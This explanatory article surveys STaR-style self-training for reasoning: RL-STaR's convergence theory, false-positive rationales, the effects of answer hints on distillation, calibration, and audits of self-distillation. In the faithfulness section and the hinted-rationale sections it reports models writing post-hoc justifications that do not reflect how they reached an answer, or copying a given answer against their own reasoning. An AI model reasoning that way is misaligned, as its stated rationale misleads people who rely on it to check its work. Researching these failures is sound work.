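*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically when the loop improves a model, under several simplifying assumptions. Each rationale has a fixed number of steps, and each step has the same number of options, M, one of which is correct. The model sees only the previous step, never the original question. Training reproduces the filtered data exactly, so if 69% of the kept rationales take the correct option at some step, the new model takes it 69% of the time. The model samples at random, unlike STaR's. The theory leaves out rationalization, so it covers only the half of STaR that learns from unaided successes.

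A number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the model is at a step. The chance of taking the correct option is

(1 + (M − 1)δ) / M

At δ = 0 this is a pure guess, and at δ = 1 it is certainty.

The smallest case has two steps with two options each. If both steps have the same δ, each is correct with probability (1 + δ)/2. The final answer is right if both steps are correct, and also if both are wrong, because the second error cancels the first. So the accuracy of the answer is

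((1 + δ)/2)² + ((1 − δ)/2)² = (1 + δ²)/2

Take δ = 0.2, which makes each step correct 60% of the time. Both steps are correct in 36% of rationales and both are wrong in 16%. The filter keeps these 52% and discards the rest. Among the rationales it keeps, 36/52 or 69% have correct steps, so the next model takes the correct step 69% of the time instead of 60%. In general, the new value is

δ′ = 2δ / (1 + δ²)

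While δ is small, it almost doubles with every iteration. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Iterations completed | δ | Each step correct | Answer correct | Kept rationales with both steps wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.997 | 99.8% | 99.7% | almost none |

The model starts with accuracy barely above 50% and trains on data in which nearly a third of the rationales are false positives, yet it becomes almost perfect in four iterations. The false positives disappear because they require two errors that cancel, which becomes rarer as the model makes fewer errors at each step.

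If both steps start at chance, the filter keeps equal numbers of rationales with two correct steps and with two wrong ones, so every later model also guesses at chance. If only one step starts at chance, training can still improve it if the other is above chance. For example, if δ is 0 at one step and 0.2 at the other, most of the kept rationales have the correct option at both steps, and δ is 0.2 at both after one iteration.

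The general theorem, for any number of steps and options, has the same three cases:

- If every step starts above chance, every step improves at each iteration and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If exactly one step starts at chance, the first iteration lifts it above chance, and from then on every step improves.
- If two or more steps start at chance, nothing improves.

In the second case the increase can be tiny, because the weak step's new δ is the product of the other steps' δ values. In a five-step problem where the other four steps each have δ = 0.2, the new δ is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

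Chang and colleagues tested this by retraining small language models, including GPT-2, from scratch on noisy examples to set the starting accuracy of each step. The tasks were interleaving two strings of binary digits and converting decimal numbers to binary. When every step started above chance, accuracy rose roughly as the theory predicted, but faster. GPT-2 could therefore bootstrap on these narrow tasks, which had a short list of allowed outputs, when given a suitable starting point.

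According to the theorem, accuracy should stay flat when two steps start at chance. In the experiments it rose, because the steps that had started above chance kept improving and in some cases became nearly perfect. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the theorem's assumption that a model reproduces its training data exactly. A real model gives extra probability to whatever is most common in the data, so a step that slightly favours the correct option favours it more after each round. A lower sampling temperature strengthens this effect. Even so, the two weak steps kept accuracy from getting close to 100%.

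The most important assumption is that the model has no access to the question after the first step. Ordinary language models do have access, and Chang and colleagues show what happens in the two-step example if the second step can also use the question. Every rationale the filter keeps ends in the right answer for its question, so after one iteration the model has learned to give that answer whether or not the middle step is correct. Every rationale then passes the filter. With the starting values above, the model would answer every question correctly, but 31% of its rationales would permanently contain a wrong middle step. Chang and colleagues reply that in practice models rely mostly on the last few steps, which makes the assumption roughly true. How true it is surely varies from task to task.

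The threshold is also hard to apply to a task like GSM8K. A model can write anything as its next step, so there is no fixed list of options and no obvious level of chance. A cruder but practical test is to count how many questions the base model gets right in a sample that includes easy ones.

### Getting a stuck loop moving

If that count is close to zero, changing the training algorithm is unlikely to help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes experiments on a graph search task that the base model never solved. Rewarding partial progress, assigning credit more finely to individual steps and encouraging diverse attempts all failed. Mixing in easier versions of the problem worked, because the model could learn from those first and build up to the hard ones. GPT-J learned addition without hints in the same way. This approach requires some problems that the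 model can solve at least sometimes.

Another option is a little ordinary fine-tuning before the loop begins. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) traces the success of reinforcement learning to habits the model already has: checking its work, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. A small amount of fine-tuning on these habits produced large gains even in models that lacked them. Koh and colleagues note that several STaR variants also begin with a round of supervised training or with a model already tuned to follow instructions.

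The remaining option is to show the model the answer, as rationalization does, but the theory doesn't cover this. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives an idea of how much data this can yield. A model with 3 billion parameters attempted each problem once and, if it failed, revised its attempt once with access to the reference answer.

| Task | Solved unaided | Failures repaired | Problems with a usable answer |
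|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.21% | 92.25% | 92.27% |
| Clock reading | 0.03% | 56.84% | 56.85% |

Filtering alone would have collected almost nothing on either task. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem didn't help either. Accuracy on clock reading stayed at zero, and on the jigsaws the 3B model did no better than random ordering. So a hint can solve the shortage of data when these methods fail. But the last column counts answers that a model produced after being shown the reference, and a high count doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to find such answers without it.

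## Checking the reasoning and deciding whether to use hints

The answer filter checks only a rationale's final answer, so it keeps more false positives when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are correct, and they make up nearly a quarter of the rationales the filter keeps. With two options, half of the guesses are correct, and they make up 43%.

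### What false positives look like

Zelikman and colleagues collected CommonsenseQA rationales that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The rationale for the correct answer, "tree", includes the statement that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. A more common fault is restating the question as a requirement and asserting that the answer meets it, without explaining why.

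On GSM8K, solutions with far fewer calculations than the reference solution usually reached the right answer by luck, but some were valid shortcuts. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles of three kinds and drops off half of each kind at the first house. The reference solution works through each kind in turn, while the model just halved 180. Step counts are therefore useful for choosing which rationales to read, but deleting rationales by step count would also remove sound ones.

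Koh and colleagues measured how much favouring hard questions increases false positives. They had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning in samples of 100 rationales that had passed the filter, and found that false positives rose by 9% on average over four datasets. This makes sense, because when a model can rarely solve a question properly, more of its right answers come from luck.

### Do people prefer STaR's rationales?

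Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR, and added a human-written rationale for each. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the three rationales for ten of the questions. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the few-shot one (p = .039).

The raters were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationale to the human one, but some of the human rationales were very poor. The one explaining why fungus grows in caves was "Rivers flow trough valleys", a sentence that appears over 400 times in one version of that dataset. The researchers don't think this result shows human-level reasoning.

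The ranking measures how convincing a rationale is to someone who already has the answer, not whether the reasoning would lead anyone to it. Participants had to treat the marked answer as correct and judge how well each rationale justified it. In one of the STaR rationales they saw, the premise is that people who go to court are likely to have hurt feelings, and the conclusion is that instituting civil action results in going to court. The model in this survey was also trained without rationalization, so the ranking provides no evidence about hinted rationales.

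### Faithfulness and bias

A sound rationale can still be unfaithful. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it, and the filter would never detect this. They also point out that writing a rationale first improves accuracy, so the rationales must help on average, but this doesn't show whether any particular rationale reflects how the model got its answer.

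"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" also warns about bias. STaR reinforces whatever leads to the right answers on its dataset, so if a stereotype helps to predict those answers, training will amplify it. Hints can make this worse by drawing out biased answers that the model wouldn't have given without them.

The paper offers some early reassurance with an example in which the model was asked where a woman might store her sunglasses. The model wrote that sunglasses go in purses and didn't mention gender. This isn't very reassuring, since "purse" would be an odd answer for a man. Gender may well have influenced the answer even though the rationale left it out.

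### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that STaR damages calibration because the model trains only on successes and never learns what failure looks like. They ran three iterations on MATH, a set of competition problems, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

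| Model | Accuracy before and after STaR (%) | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.3 / 3.5 | 0.841 / 0.838 |
| Llama-3 3B | 7.6 / 7.4 | 0.376 / 0.382 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.3 / 13.5 | 0.496 / 0.494 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 41.4 / 38.2 | 0.101 / 0.124 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 40.7 / 43.2 | 0.093 / 0.273 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 45.9 / 49.5 | 0.196 / 0.179 |

The damage is severe for one model, slight for another and negligible for the rest. The Llama models barely changed in accuracy either, so they are a weak test. Even the Qwen 4B model got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, although its confidence was less accurate overall.

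Yeom and colleagues propose also training the model to label its own attempts as right or wrong, which uses the failures STaR discards. This lowered the 4B model's error to 0.137 but raised the 1.7B model's to 0.297. It is safer to measure a STaR model's confidence before relying on it than to assume it got better or worse.

### After the model has seen the answer

A hinted model can copy the answer even when its reasoning supports a different one. Zelikman and colleagues found a clear case in runs whose training data included some hinted examples. For the question about Billy waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station". The filter keeps this reasoning because "train station" is the official answer. Without the hint, the same reasoning would probably have ended in "airport"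 and failed the filter.

The base model did similar things before any training. In the paper's random sample of ten of its hinted rationales, three only restate the question and name the answer. In another, the model notes that a capital city is the location of a state's capital and concludes that a town's courthouse is in the center of town.

Koh and colleagues turned hints off for both of their math datasets because hints noticeably lowered accuracy. Hints did not noticeably lower GPT-J's accuracy on GSM8K, but the model trained on too few hinted rationales there for them to reduce accuracy much.

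### A controlled test of hinted solutions

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the hint. Qwen3-8B solved the same 935 math problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. The researchers kept only correct solutions, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, and tested both copies without hints. The scores are percent correct, averaged over three training runs.

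| Test | Trained on unhinted solutions | Trained on hinted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, general knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice, science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own unhinted solutions did not lower that score, but training on the hinted ones lowered it by 16 points, even though every solution in both sets was correct. The hinted solutions caused no drop on the easiest MATH-500 problems and a 27-point drop on AIME. On multiple-choice questions, the differences were within the noise.

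The hinted solutions' shorter length did not cause the lower score of the model trained on them. When the researchers cut the unhinted solutions to the same length, the model trained on those still scored 95.0% on MATH-500. How early the answer appeared mattered more. It appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of hinted solutions and 27% of unhinted ones. Training only on the hinted solutions with an early answer gave a score of 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for the other hinted solutions. Deleting the line that first stated the answer raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

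Asking the model to reason towards the answer caused most of the drop. With the answer still in the prompt, telling the model to derive the result first and state it only at the end gave 90.7%. Two more neutral prompts gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

This experiment differs from STaR in that every problem got a hint, there was only one round of training, and the model could already solve nearly everything on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues also ran a version closer to STaR, with hints only for problems the model had failed. Adding those hinted solutions to the unhinted ones in the training data lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2% for Qwen3-8B, and from 92.2% to 90.7% for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The second model had scored 79.6% before training, so it still gained 11.1 points from the mixture, compared with 12.6 from the unhinted solutions alone.

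### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that telling a model not to give the answer away can backfire. They gave a model a request and a finished response, and asked for the reasoning in between. In one version, they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

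That instruction slightly reduced the overlap in wording between reasoning and response, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the paper's normalized scale. But a second measure, how much more predictable each next word of the reasoning becomes when the model is given the response, rose from 47.5 to 52.5. The reasoning therefore depended more on the answer, although the lower overlap made it look more independent.

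Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. The analogy is plausible, but the measurements show only that dependence rose, not why.

Qwen3-8B, trained on reasoning from a much larger model, did slightly better on three benchmarks when the larger model had been told to hide the answer, but worse on multi-turn conversation (35.5% against 38.2%). Having the larger model write an abstract outline of the steps before the reasoning gave better results on all four benchmarks. All three versions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a math competition, from 70% before training to 33.3% with the plain prompt, 35% with the instruction to hide the answer and 40% with the outline. The training requests contained little competition math, so visible answers may not be the only cause of the drop.

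The setting differs greatly from STaR's. The requests were ordinary chat messages, the "answer" was a whole response, and there was no single correct result to filter on. This may also be why the instruction to derive first worked better for Lee and colleagues. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust filters that only look for wording. *SkillFactory* deletes every rationale that contains the word "hint", which removes mentions of the hint but may leave rationales that still depend on it.

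### Lost expressions of doubt

Hints can also change the style of reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step. On 100 fairly hard math problems, the 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used about 183 of these words per attempt. When the prompt included a full worked solution, it used about 9, and its responses shrank from roughly 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

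They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without the solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 65.5 |

A model trained on confident, direct solutions learns to write that way even when it has no solution to follow, which gives it fewer chances to catch its mistakes. The two sets of responses also differed greatly in length, so this comparison alone can't prove that the lack of expressed doubt caused the drop.

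STaR's hint is only the final answer, so it is much smaller. When Kim and colleagues removed the long thinking section from the worked solution and kept only the short write-up, the model still used about 160 of these words. The final answer alone would probably suppress even fewer, but they didn't test that.

### Two audits of token-level training

Much of the recent work on privileged information uses a different procedure from STaR, usually called on-policy self-distillation. The student model writes a response from the question alone. The teacher, a copy of the student, is also given a worked solution or other feedback, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the student's response. The student then trains to match those probabilities. STaR instead trains on complete rationales that the hinted model wrote and that passed a filter, so results for one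 method don't carry over directly to the other.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu et al., 2026) re-examined two of these methods and found that much of their reported success had other causes. One method's reported gains were on coding problems that were also in its training set. On new problems, the method lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7. Training on any one of four sciences with this method lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points.

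For the second method, the researchers replaced the worked solution with the solution to a different problem, or removed it. The teacher reasoned in Qwen3's long "thinking" mode, and the student answered with that mode off. The student's average on three math competitions was 19.3% before training. It rose to 33.1% with the right solution, 33.2% with another problem's solution and 44.6% with no solution. The student was learning to reason at length like the teacher, and the solution had no visible benefit.

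*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, by Qiu and Agarwal (2026), reaches a similar conclusion and looks for where the information gets lost. The teacher clearly benefits from seeing the solution, but even then it flagged only 13% to 26% of the student's passages that contained an error.

One of their experiments is fairly close to STaR. A teacher with access to the solution wrote corrections to the student's failed attempts, and the student was fine-tuned on the corrections that were right and self-contained. The student got better at predicting such corrections, but not reliably better at solving problems. When corrections replaced all the usual training, the 4B model's average score on five math competitions fell 7.3 points below its starting score, and the 8B model's fell 2.4 points. The pilot was small, and the models already solved about 90% of the held-out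 questions from the correction set, which left little room to improve.

The audit did find that a modified method, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal due to the solution alone, improved on the starting models by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Without the solution, the teacher here would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing, so the solution must have contributed something.

### When hints are worth trying

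The best argument for hints is that they produce training data from problems the model can't solve without them. Qiu and Agarwal selected competition problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. In fresh attempts, the 8B model solved none of them from the problem alone and 58.6% when given the worked solution. However, about a third of the successes, across all three model sizes, closely copied the solution, and fewer than half were self-contained.

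Hints look most promising when the model solves very few questions without them and easier questions aren't available. They are also less risky for multiple-choice questions, where they probably helped GPT-J on CommonsenseQA and Lee and colleagues found no harm. For math problems, if the model already solves a good share of them, the evidence favours using the compute to draw more samples without hints.

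For any task, it's worth running the loop once with hints and once without, on the same questions and with the same amount of training. One pair of runs may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7B model on another model's solutions, hints lowered the score by 16.8 points in one run and 4.0 in another, and raised it slightly in a third.

Before training, it's worth searching the hinted rationales for phrases such as "the given answer" and checking how early the answer appears. An answer in the first fifth of a long rationale is a warning sign if it happens much more often with hints than without. Across eight models, that difference correlated closely with how much accuracy each model lost. This position check is less useful for rationales of one or two sentences, which someone has to read.

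Reading 100 hinted and 100 unhinted rationales should be enough to spot a serious problem. A reader can cover the final answer and check whether the reasoning leads to it, a test the airport rationale immediately fails.

The final check is to test the model on new questions, preferably including some that are harder or from a related subject. In the audit by Adhinarta and colleagues, the coding gains held up on new test cases for old problems but disappeared on new problems. A test set of easy questions would have missed most of the damage that Lee and colleagues found.
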